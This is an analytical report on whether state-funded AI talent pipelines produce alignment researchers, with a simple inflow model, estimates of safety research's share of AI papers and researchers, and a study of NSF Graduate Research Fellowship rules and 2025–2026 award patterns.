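# Whether National AI Talent Pipelines Produce Alignment Researchers

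## What a talent pipeline is and what would change its output

A national AI talent pipeline is the set of courses, fellowships, grants and visa routes a state uses to increase its supply of AI researchers. Governments usually fund these pipelines hoping for economic growth or a stronger position against rival states, and they tend to measure them by the number of people they train. Alignment research is research on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human oversight as they grow more capable. It draws on many of the same skills as the rest of AI, so a country with more AI researchers will plausibly have more alignment researchers too. How many more depends on who chooses trainees' research topics and when.

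The *AI Talent Report* (2025), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, describes a pipeline with three channels into AI work. People train at American universities, immigrate, or switch from other lines of work. To estimate the size of the first channel, the Council reviewed 2,320 academic fields and classed 154 as relevant to AI. It included this many because few degrees are labelled as AI. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "Artificial intelligence" in 2022, against 1,484 in "Computer science". The report also counts a machine-learning graduate who works in finance as potential AI talent, since pay or policy could draw that person back. This approach is reasonable for estimating labour supply, but a count of degrees doesn't show what the graduates research.

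### Where the topic gets chosen

The stages run roughly in this order: degree, student fellowship, doctorate, grant-funded post, visa, job. Many people skip a stage, and foreign students need a visa well before the end.

A bachelor's or taught master's degree determines a student's field but rarely a research topic. Student fellowships can leave the topic open too. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal research funder, expects to make about 1,500 awards in the current competition for its Graduate Research Fellowship Program, each with a stipend of $37,000 a year for three years. Applicants submit a research plan, but it does not bind them. NSF's *Frequently Asked Questions for Applicants* describes the programme as one that "funds people, not specific projects". Applicants also pick a subfield from a list that includes "Artificial Intelligence" under all ten major fields, from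 chemistry to the social sciences, but does not include AI safety or alignment under any of them. Students can therefore use the fellowship to work on alignment or on something unrelated, such as forecasting sea ice.

Most researchers settle on a topic during their doctorate, as a compromise between their interests, their supervisor's expertise and the terms of the grant that pays their stipend. After the doctorate, a funder can set the topic directly through earmarked funding, which is public money that recipients can spend only on a named research topic. The Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up with other governments, companies and philanthropists, awarded over £27 million this way in its first round. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Earmarked funding can equally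 direct researchers away from safety. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) urges postdoctoral fellowships that combine AI with a scientific discipline, and those fellows would mostly do physics or chemistry.

Visa rules affect who stays in the country. Non-citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant American doctorates in 2022, by the Council's count, so the effect on headcount can be large. But visa rules seldom select by research topic. China's new visa for foreign science and engineering graduates, for example, selects by field. He and Eckhardt of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, contrast it with recent American restrictions.

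When a researcher takes a job, the employer chooses again what they work on. Someone with a doctorate on the inner workings of neural networks may spend the next ten years making them cheaper to train. The choices that matter most are therefore made at the doctorate, the research grant and the job, while much of the public effort to enlarge the pipeline goes into degrees, fellowships and visas.

### Five kinds of research

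UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as work on making AI do what people intend without causing harm, and on keeping people in control of it. One of the funded projects is Scientist AI, a system from the non-profit LawZero in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning.

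AI safety research includes alignment, but also robustness (whether a system behaves safely in a wide range of circumstances), interpretability (how far people can understand a model's inner workings), tests for dangerous capabilities, and misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, sums up the aim as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". A typical safety project outside alignment is an uplift study, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a comparison of how well people perform a task with an AI model and without one. If the task is a step towards a biological weapon, the result matters for safety even when the model is perfectly obedient, because an obedient model would help the person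 making the weapon.

Many public funders use an even broader category, trustworthy AI research, which combines parts of AI safety research with work on fairness, privacy and explainability. It includes, for example, testing whether a credit-scoring model discriminates illegally. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by their keywords and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 mixed. If a government funded a similar mix, its total for trustworthy AI would be about twice its figure for safety. The two groups of researchers are also largely separate, as over 80% of the collaborations in the paper's author network stayed within one community.

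Capability research aims mainly to make AI systems more able, faster or cheaper. An example is developing a new variant of gradient descent, the procedure by which a neural network learns from its errors. Application research uses existing AI methods in another domain, such as building a model to detect intruders on a computer network. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks research trends, excludes both examples from its count of AI safety papers. It also excludes most work on privacy but includes work on explainability and undesired bias, so its "AI safety" is closer to what funders call trustworthy AI.

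These boundaries are imprecise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find it appealing to define AI safety as work that aims to reduce the harms AI systems cause, but argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about the field. A more practical problem is that a single project can serve both safety and capability. AISI's alignment funding also went to a Stanford project on optimisers, the algorithms that carry out training. The researchers want to make training outcomes easier to predict and steer, and will test whether a technical change can also speed up convergence and improve performance. A classifier built on ETO's definition might well label the resulting paper as capability research.

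*Safetywashing* (2024) describes the same entanglement in benchmarks. Where a safety score rises with general ability, a developer can train a larger model and advertise the gain as safety progress. *Safetywashing* and the earlier *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) both propose crediting research with a safety advance only if it improves safety relative to general capabilities. That is a good test of a method with measurable results, but it is harder to apply to a first-year doctoral student, so any headcount of safety researchers will involve some judgement calls.

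Sorting trainees into alignment and capability researchers also leaves out other careers. Many trainees go into application research, which NSF encourages by listing AI under every major field. Others leave research for banks or ordinary software work. A commenter on *Defining alignment research* adds that studying neural networks purely out of curiosity is basic science, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research. A low count of alignment researchers therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the cohort is advancing the most capable systems.

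### A model of the inflow

Suppose that N people enter AI training in a year and a fraction *a* of them train on a safety topic. A fraction *r* of that group still work on safety afterwards, which is retention. Of everyone else, a fraction *c* move into safety work later, which is conversion. The safety share of the inflow, meaning the fraction of the year's entrants who end up in AI safety research, is then

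f = ar + (1 − a)c

and the number of people is N times f. All the values below are invented; such real retention and conversion figures as exist come mainly from specialist safety fellowships.

If N is 1,000, *a* is 0.05, *r* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.01, then 50 people train on a safety topic and 35 of them stay. Of the other 950, 9.5 convert, which brings the total to 44.5 safety researchers, or 4.45% of the intake.

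| Change from the starting case | Entrants | End up in safety | Safety share of inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 44.5 | 4.45% |
| Double the intake | 2,000 | 89 | 4.45% |
| Raise *a* from 0.05 to 0.10 | 1,000 | 79 | 7.9% |
| Raise *r* from 0.7 to 0.9 | 1,000 | 54.5 | 5.45% |
| Raise *c* from 0.01 to 0.03 | 1,000 | 63.5 | 6.35% |

Doubling the intake doubles the number of safety researchers but leaves their share unchanged. Raising conversion by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to the share, because it acts on 950 people. Raising retention by one point adds only 0.05, because it acts on 50, and even perfect retention would lift the share to only 5.95%. Raising *a* by one point adds *r* − *c*, here 0.69 points. If people who trained on safety were no more likely than others to end up working in it, that difference would be zero and adding safety places would not raise the share.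 These figures don't show which change is cheapest, since a point of conversion may cost far more than a point of retention.

The distinction between intake and topic also appears in policy proposals. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, recommends scholarships for specific topics in that area in the short term and a general expansion of AI scholarships and grants in the long term. Topic scholarships raise *a*, while general expansion raises N and can lower the share of safety researchers if safety places do not grow with it. If total intake doubles to 2,000 and safety places stay at 50, *a* falls to 0.025. The number of safety researchers then rises to 54.5, but their share drops to 2.7%.

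The fractions also depend on each other. A government that doubles its safety places may fill the new ones with less committed students. If only 30% of the extra 50 students stay in safety, average retention falls to 0.5 and the share is 5.9% instead of the 7.9% in the table.

Conversion takes different forms. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to start from an open problem stated in terms they already know, and lists programmes that pair newcomers with mentors. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) examines whether machine-learning staff at IT consultancies could take on alignment and evaluation work. Unfamiliarity with the field may be one obstacle. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 47% knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well", but academics and industry researchers had rarely heard the field's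 more theoretical terms. The survey didn't measure conversion, and its sample is small and two-thirds academic, so it is only weak evidence about why conversion might be low.

### Share and number

Whether a bigger intake changes the make-up of the whole field depends on who is in the field already. Write *s* for the safety share among the R researchers now at work, and assume for simplicity that every entrant becomes an AI researcher and nobody retires. After one cohort the field's share is

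s + (f − s) × N/(R + N)

If *f* equals *s*, the second term vanishes and increasing *N* doesn't change the share. Consider a hypothetical field of 20,000 people with a safety share of 2%. Adding a cohort of 1,000 with a safety share of 4.45% raises the field's share to 2.12%, and doubling the cohort raises it to 2.22%. If the field started at 8%, the same cohorts would lower its share to 7.83% and 7.68%. The field's current share therefore matters as much as the pipeline's figures, and it has been changing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* puts safety at 8.3% of papers accepted at two leading conferences in 2026. When some entrants leave research, the field's share should be compared with the safety share among those who stay. If half of the 1,000 leave and all 44.5 safety researchers remain, that share is 8.9%.

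*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason to care about the share even when the number is going up. When capabilities advance faster, the field spends less time at each level and so completes less safety research before the next one arrives. If extra safety researchers come with a proportionate number of capability researchers, they may only keep pace with the faster progress. On this argument, the ratio to watch is safety researchers to capability researchers. Two pipelines with the same f can have quite different effects if one sends most of its other graduates into medical imaging and the other sends them to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

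The argument for using the number of alignment researchers, rather than their share of the field, is that research results are reusable. A method for detecting deception in a model takes the same work to discover whether ten companies or a thousand go on to use it, so doubling the number of people looking for it helps, whatever everyone else is doing. Modellers have not settled which quantity to use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models computing power, not people, makes part of the growth in safety knowledge depend on safety's share of resources, and a variant uses the absolute amount instead.

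*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that faster science can improve safety even at a constant mix. In its model, large organisations hold the newest technology and use it for defence, while the danger comes from small ones that lag T years behind. If science grows at a rate g, the defenders' lead is proportional to (1 + g)^T. With a ten-year lag, growth of 2% a year gives a factor of 1.22 and growth of 4% gives 1.48. The advantage disappears if small organisations get the newest capabilities immediately. The model also seems a poor fit for alignment, where the hazard is the newest system itself and the defenders have no lag to exploit.

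The argument from reusable results still holds despite that objection, but a larger intake also produces many people who don't become safety researchers. In the invented example, doubling the intake adds about 45 safety researchers and about 955 other people. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how many of the 955 go into capability research.

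## What share of AI research is about safety

Published estimates of safety's share of AI papers range from 2% to 8.3%. They differ mostly because they cover different years, and safety's share has risen steeply since 2023. Much of the remaining difference comes from how they define safety. Counts of people are rougher, and nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI researchers who work on safety.

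### English-language papers and national differences

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs a classifier over the English-language AI articles in a database of more than 280 million scholarly works. According to its *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on words, venues and dates, to label a larger set automatically, and trained the classifier on those labels. In testing, 73.1% of the articles the classifier flagged were about safety, and it flagged 79.8% of the safety articles.

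At face value, those two errors nearly cancel out, and the true number of safety articles is about 92% of the number flagged. But the pool of labelled articles included extra papers from safety-related conferences and workshops. Safety is rarer in the ordinary literature, so false alarms will make up more of the flagged articles there, and the published totals are probably somewhat too high. Human readers also disagree about what counts as safety research. When other researchers relabelled 256 of the articles, their labels matched the originals 75% of the time.

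*The state of global AI safety research*, ETO's first analysis, found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017–2022, or 2% of all AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published in 2017–2021, and 1% of Chinese papers. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023, but the share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research had also grown.

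The current edition of ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, covers 2019–2024. Dividing the article counts in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* data by the Emerging Technology Observatory's totals for all of AI gives these national shares:

| Country | AI articles | Safety articles | Safety share of articles | Growth in AI articles | Growth in safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
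| United States | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5% | 35% | 66% |
| Germany | 66,723 | 2,588 | 3.9% | 43% | 139% |
| Canada | 44,181 | 1,486 | 3.4% | 43% | 137% |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2% | 48% | 119% |
| France | 40,424 | 1,159 | 2.9% | 11% | 109% |
| Japan | 57,389 | 931 | 1.6% | 14% | 130% |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5% | 119% | 365% |
| India | 186,797 | 2,327 | 1.2% | 212% | 1,481% |

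The same data imply a worldwide share of roughly 3%, while *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical applications at about 10% of AI research. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in every country in the table. Between 2019 and 2024, its share of American articles rose by about a quarter, while its share of Chinese articles roughly doubled from a much lower base.

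The gap between the United States and China is hard to interpret. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and nobody knows whether safety is more or less common among them. The two countries also publish different mixes of AI research. State Grid, China's electricity network operator, is among the ten companies that publish the most AI articles worldwide, and few of its articles are likely to concern AI safety. Safety's share was 4.1% at Tsinghua University, one of China's leading research universities, which is close to the American average, but 1.9% at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which publishes far more.

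These figures also can't show which country trained the researchers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) explains in its notes on the Almanac that an article counts for the country where its authors work, and for both countries if its authors work in two. A Tsinghua graduate who publishes from Berkeley therefore adds to the American total. Comparing editions is also risky. The American share of the world's safety articles fell from 40% in the first edition to 30% in the second and 21% in the third, but ETO improved its data on authors' employers between editions, and an unknown part of the fall is due to that change.

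### The main conferences

The annual conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish much of the most influential machine-learning research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on each paper's title and abstract. There were four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

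*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) adds the main conferences on language processing and AI ethics to the venues in the first count. It classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences to test whether safety research deals with racial harm (it almost never does), but its totals also help estimate safety's share of AI research.

| Year | Safety share of papers, three conferences | Safety share of papers, ten conferences |
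|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | not covered |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026 | 8.3% (without NeurIPS) | not covered |

The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both counts used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and similar definitions of safety. Silva also ran a check with a model from another family, and the two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics candidates. They agreed less well on whether that concern was a main aim of the paper or a side note. That second judgement removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates, which lowered safety's share over the six years from 4.6% to 3.1%.

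Roytburg and Miller's keyword-based count gives a similar share. They found 2,874 pure safety papers among 102,329 from 2020–2025, or 2.8%. Including mixed papers raises the share to 3.4%.

The safety share is higher at the conferences (8.3%) than in ETO's data (3%), even though ETO uses a broader definition, mostly because the two figures cover different years. ETO's figure is an average over 2019–2024, so it leaves out the following two years, in which the conference share doubled. In 2019–2024 the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were about safety, so the broader definition does give the higher share when the years match.

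Of the safety papers at the three conferences, 657 are on interpretability and 457 are on alignment training, which means training models to behave as people want. Another 298 are on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors), 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures), 199 on safeguards, and 164 on scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves). The other eleven subfields account for 267 papers, including only nine on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

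Few of these papers are alignment research in the narrow sense. Alignment training, scalable oversight, monitoring, deception, control, the theory of agents and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) together account for 749 papers, or 1.3% of all accepted papers. Including interpretability raises the share to 2.5%. A government that wants alignment researchers should probably look at the range of 1.3% to 2.5% before the 8.3%.

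Some of the growth since 2023 comes more from researchers studying different models than from a change in their concerns. Silva classifies work on adversarial robustness as reliability if the target is a narrow vision model, and as safety if it is a language model or an agent. A researcher who was fooling image classifiers in 2019 and is fooling chatbots now is therefore counted as working on safety, perhaps with much the same methods.

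The growth is also too fast for new training places to explain much of it. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026. Most people who started a doctorate in 2023 have not finished, although many will have published already. A large part of the increase probably comes from people already in AI who switched to safety, which counts as conversion whether or not they stay.

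### Counting people

The usual way to count safety researchers is to list safety organisations and estimate how many staff each has. This method gives about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical safety work in 2022 and about 620 in 2025, the latter across 68 active organisations. Governance, policy and advocacy add roughly 100 FTEs in 2022 and 500 in 2025. A curve fitted to the technical data since 2010 rises by 21% a year. There is no comparable count for 2026, but growth at that rate would bring the technical total to about 750.

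Between 2022 and 2025 the technical headcount doubled, while safety papers at the three big conferences rose from 48 to 744. The headcount grew more slowly partly because the list covers organisations known for safety work and misses people who do such work elsewhere. University groups make up only about 130 of the 620 FTEs, and the technical list has a single Chinese entry, a ten-person group at Peking University. The list can also undercount the groups it includes. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10. Other counts are too high. The non-technical list counts 25 FTEs at a Cambridge research centre, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from advanced AI.

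Counting conference papers has the opposite problem, because much safety work never goes to a conference. The three evaluation organisations on the technical list, including Britain's AISI, employ about 100 FTEs, or 16% of the total, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities account for 55 conference papers, or 2.4%. Staff who test models for a government or a developer often write reports instead, and other researchers publish on blogs. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built from about 350 starting papers and later work that cites at least three of them. Readers pointed out that it was missing influential web articles and forum posts.

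Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers in their dataset were purely about safety, about fifteen times the technical headcount. Only 1,233 of them had two or more papers in the dataset. The other 87% had one safety paper at these conferences between 2020 and 2025. Some are students whose second paper hasn't appeared yet, and others are specialists who publish elsewhere. Many are probably researchers who worked on safety once or helped on a colleague's project. The field had several hundred, well over a thousand, or nearly ten thousand members in 2025, depending on how much commitment the term "safety researcher" implies.

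Calculating a share from any of these numbers requires the total number of AI researchers, counted in the same way. *Unintentional AI safety research* attempted the comparison a few years ago and found no reliable total. The nearest substitute was the 15,920 people who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019. Dividing an estimated 400 safety workers by that number gives 2.5%, but the 400 were full-time posts, including some in strategy and governance, while the NeurIPS total included occasional authors. For now, the share of papers is the better guide to the field's make-up.

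### Who writes the safety papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 retrievable papers had a confirmed link to one of these, either as an author's employer or in the acknowledgements. The other 804 (84%) had no confirmed link.

In 2019 the figure was 5 of 9, but nine papers are too few to establish a trend. Combining all the years before 2026 gives a firmer comparison. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a link over the whole period, including roughly a third of those from before 2026 and a sixth of those from 2026. The search misses an estimated 10% of affiliations, and its hand-compiled list may not include newer organisations. Correcting for the 10% would raise the 2026 count from 150 to about 167, which would not change the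 overall result.

The rest probably came from ordinary university groups. In ETO's much larger collection, eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles are universities or public research institutes, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 and Tsinghua with 588. The ten most active companies together have 1,787, at most about 3% of the total. Companies probably account for a larger share at the big conferences, and some of the 804 papers may come from firms missing from the list.

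*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* also suggests that most safety papers come from academics following ordinary career incentives, which reward novelty and citations, and expresses doubt that many of the papers reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is one reader's impression. If it is right, using funding to raise the safety share might not have a lasting effect, since academics who took up the topic because it was fashionable could drop it when it no longer is.

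Nobody seems to have established whether public money paid for these papers. The search counted philanthropic funders and found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 papers and the next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. Its results include nothing on NSF, UK Research and Innovation (Britain's main public research funder) or their Chinese counterpart. The closest data come from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which extracted funders' names from AI conference papers to study industry money. Of 114,090 papers, 45,893 listed any funding.

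Because 60% of papers include no funding information, even a thorough search of acknowledgements would miss a good deal of public support, possibly including professors' salaries and students' stipends. The search would still be worth doing and should take little work, because the code for the existing one is public and would mainly need a longer list of names. Until somebody runs it, the evidence shows at most that public institutions host much of the work. If state funders pay for most of the 804 papers, they already support far more safety research than their earmarked programmes suggest.

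### Safety work that also advances capability

All these counts rest on the assumption that a paper is about either safety or something else. That assumption is weakest for alignment training, because the same methods that make a model follow instructions and respect people's wishes also make it a better product. A sceptic could therefore classify many of the 457 papers as capability research.

*Safetywashing* tested a version of this worry in 2024 by checking whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. The researchers collected models' scores on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They used the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most, as each model's capability score. For chat models, it captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the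 rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two replies | 62.1% |
| ANLI | Robustness to deliberately difficult text | 81.5% |
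| Calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| TAP | Resistance to automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the two preference benchmarks are close to being capability tests themselves. More capable models, however, did worse on resistance to misuse.

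The paper also describes verbal arguments for and against alignment work. One argument for it is that a system's skills may carry over to new situations when its goals do not, so a more able model could be more dangerous unless someone works on its goals directly. One argument against it is that people prefer cleverer answers, so training a model on their preferences trains it to be cleverer. The researchers consider both kinds of argument poor guides and want measurements instead.

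The table below shows how the share of safety papers at the three conferences changes if one accepts the objection in full. The lower rows also exclude scalable oversight and adversarial robustness. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that at least some benchmarks in these two areas track capability closely.

| Papers counted, 2019–2026 | Number | Safety share of papers |
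|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| Also without scalable oversight | 1,707 | 3.1% |
| Also without adversarial robustness | 1,409 | 2.5% |

The last row excludes more than the evidence warrants, because it also removes the work on resisting attacks that did not track capability. Removing only alignment training would reduce the 2026 share from 8.3% to about 6.7%, if the topic was as common that year as in the whole period. Even if all 457 papers had appeared in 2026, that year's share would still be 4.5%, three times the 2023 figure with nothing removed. Safety research's share therefore grew even if the objection is right.

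Excluding alignment training reduces the narrower count of alignment research much more. Alignment training accounts for 457 of the 749 papers in that group. Without it, 292 remain, or about 0.5% of all the papers the conferences accepted. For a government that specifically wants alignment researchers, whether to count this subfield matters more than any other question of definition.

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raised objections to the method. One said that newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety work, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive. Someone could also shift the result by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations show no intrinsic or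 causal link and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first step toward finding problems that greater scale won't solve. The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the frontier.

Another reader asked whether correlation was the right statistic. If all models score within a narrow range on a safety benchmark, and their order within that range follows capability, the correlation will be high. Yet a method aimed at the safety problem could still produce an improvement that stands out. The researcher who replied largely accepted this.

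These replies make it hard to justify removing all 457 papers. A correlation across different models describes a benchmark, but a paper on alignment training often compares two ways of training the same model. If the new method makes the model more honest and no better at mathematics, it has improved safety relative to capability, whatever the benchmark. *Safetywashing* answers that researchers have often ignored the convention of holding the model fixed. Someone would have to read the 457 papers and check how each method affected general ability to settle this. Until then, 3.4% to 4.2% is a reasonable range for the pooled share under this definition of safety.

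Labelling also makes the share hard to measure. *Safetywashing* notes that researchers have an incentive to present capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. The conference counts rely on titles and abstracts, where this is easiest to do. Silva found that 37% of the safety papers described no harm in their abstracts, which is consistent with mislabelling, although a paper on the inner workings of a model may have a safety purpose without naming a harm. But Silva also found that safety became more central to the papers as their number grew, which is the opposite of what one would expect if authors had merely been adding a fashionable word to unrelated work.

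## What state-funded AI degrees and student fellowships select for

The rapid growth in safety papers probably comes more from researchers who changed topic than from new students. Governments can also act much earlier, when a student has chosen a field but not a research topic. They can approve new degrees, decide which fields qualify for a fellowship, and award fellowships more generously in some fields than in others. The US government does the last two through its main fellowship for graduate students, whose rules favour AI as a field but not safety within AI.

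### The list of eligible fields

NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program has supported more than 70,000 students since 1952. Applicants must be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents, which excludes many of the foreign students in American AI doctorates. Students apply before graduate school or in their first year, and winners can move the money to another university after a year. Gisèle Muller-Parker, who managed the programme from 2008 to 2018, told Ambrose (2020) in *NSF Defends New Emphases in Graduate Research Fellowship Program* that it is one of the few mechanisms that put students in charge of their own research. Far more students work as research assistants on a professor's NSF grant. A fellow who wants to study alignment still needs a willing supervisor, but the supervisor doesn't need to have a safety grant already.

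Each applicant picks a major field, which determines the review panel, and a subfield, which indicates the expertise reviewers need. NSF's 2026 and 2027 lists both had AI under every major field and no safety subfield. The closest in 2026 was the computer science subfield "Fairness, Explainability, Accountability and Transparency in Analytics", which covers part of what funders call trustworthy AI. NSF dropped it for 2027, along with public policy, science policy, political science and international relations, where a student of AI governance might have applied. NSF's *Additional FAQ* attributes such updates to "changes in the scientific landscape and agency priorities" and doesn't explain individual removals.

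Until 2025, an applicant whose topic didn't fit a listed subfield could choose "Other (specify)". That option disappeared in 2026, and the 2027 rules make only the listed subfields eligible. A student of interpretability can still apply under "Machine Learning", and one who wants to prove properties of AI systems can apply under "Formal Methods, Verification, and Programming Languages", but the reviewers may not know the safety literature.

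*NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar problem described by Susan Brennan, another former programme officer. NSF has excluded research on science education from the 2027 competition. Students can still include some of it in a physics or engineering proposal, but in Brennan's view the reviewers in those fields aren't equipped to judge it, and most are somewhat biased against it. Safety applicants probably face a smaller disadvantage, since a machine-learning researcher can judge most of the methods in an alignment proposal.

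A safety subfield would cost very little and would let NSF assign suitable reviewers and count the applicants, but it might not attract many. NSF made science education an eligible field in 2010, partly to encourage applications, and Brennan says that field typically receives fewer than 1% of awards. Even so, 1% of 2,500 fellowships is 25 people a year, a noticeable addition to the roughly 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety work in 2025.

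### How AI became a priority

In February 2019 the president ordered NSF and other agencies to consider AI a priority within their existing fellowship programmes. In 2020 NSF announced that the Graduate Research Fellowship would "emphasize" AI, quantum information science and computationally intensive research. Muller-Parker told Ambrose that the programme had never singled out disciplines in this way before.

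More than 3,500 people signed a petition against the change, urging NSF to pursue its priorities through research grants and leave the fellowship neutral between fields. In an open letter, over 800 signatories argued that the emphasis would make the fellowship less diverse because students from underrepresented groups had less access to the favoured fields. Joan Ferrini-Mundy, who had led the NSF directorate that runs the programme, welcomed the change as a way to draw attention to growing areas. NSF told critics that the emphasis would not affect review or selection.

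That reply would be easy to check if NSF published success rates by field. Muller-Parker had already called for NSF to publish them, along with rates by demographic group. The 2027 rules still commit NSF to awarding fellowships in all eligible fields while "emphasizing high-priority research areas", but they don't specify how much weight those areas receive.

### Success rates in 2025

NSF had planned 2,300 fellowships for 2025 but offered 1,000 in April and another 500 in June. *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF’s 2025 GRFP Awards*, a preprint by Brennan and Muller-Parker, finds that the number of awards in each field mostly followed the number of applications in earlier years, but not in 2025. The bias was particularly strong in the second round, which excluded the life sciences even though they had the most applicants.

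Cummings (2026), in *The NSF Graduate Fellowship Was Once a Launchpad for Nobel Laureates*, reports that NSF's acting director told its governing board that two White House science officials had intervened directly in the second round. The article appeared on the site of a company that sells help with grant applications. It also gives success rates, attributed to the preprint, of 85% for AI and machine learning, 82% for quantum information science, 20% for computer science, 6.4% for psychology and below 5% for the life sciences.

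Cummings doesn't give applicant numbers for the two highest rates, but they can be estimated from award counts. According to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*, NSF made 103 awards in AI or machine learning in 2026, up 17% from the year before, and 53 in quantum science, up 39%. Those increases imply 88 AI or machine learning awards and 38 quantum science awards in 2025.

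| Field | Awards in 2025 | Reported success rate | Implied number of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 88 | 85% | about 104 |
| Quantum information science | 38 | 82% | about 46 |
| Life sciences | about 214 | below 5% | more than about 4,280 |
| All fields | 1,500 | about 10% | about 15,000 |

The figure of 104 applicants in AI seems too low. They would be less than 1% of all applicants, even though the competition lists AI under every major field. If the AI pool had stayed the same size, NSF's 103 awards in 2026 would also have gone to nearly everyone in it.

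The 85% rate probably describes a smaller group. The preprint used public data, and NSF publishes the names of fellows and of people who receive an honourable mention, which carries no money. So the rate could mean that 88 of about 104 AI students on those two lists ended up with a fellowship. It could also be the share of AI students with honourable mentions whom NSF promoted to fellowships in the second round.

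On either reading, the rate for the life sciences must have a different denominator. It implies more than 4,000 life scientists, but NSF named only 4,137 people across all fields in April, including 3,137 honourable mentions (Zhang, 2025, *NSF Seeks Partnerships to Fund Graduate Fellows*). Comparing 85% with 5% therefore greatly exaggerates AI's advantage, and 85% is not a reliable estimate of a student's odds of winning. The advantage seems real, but its size will remain unknown until NSF publishes applications by subfield.

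The counts also suggest that the second round favoured AI less than its reputation implies. Even if all 88 AI awards and all 38 quantum awards came in that round, they made up only 126 of the 500. Cummings reports that applicants from the rest of computer science, engineering, materials research and physics also received awards in it. However, the category "AI or machine learning" may be narrow, because NSF lists computer vision, robotics and language processing separately, and many students in those fields also work on AI.

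### The rebound in 2026

Sources differ on how many fellowships NSF awarded in 2026. NSF announced 2,500, from nearly 14,000 applicants, while Scientific American and Illinois Graduate College's *Record Number of Illinois Students Earn NSF Graduate Research Fellowships* both give 2,599. The larger number is probably the number of people named, and NSF's is probably rounded or allows for some who decline. Only the larger number would be a record, since NSF made 2,555 awards in 2023. The estimates below use 2,599.

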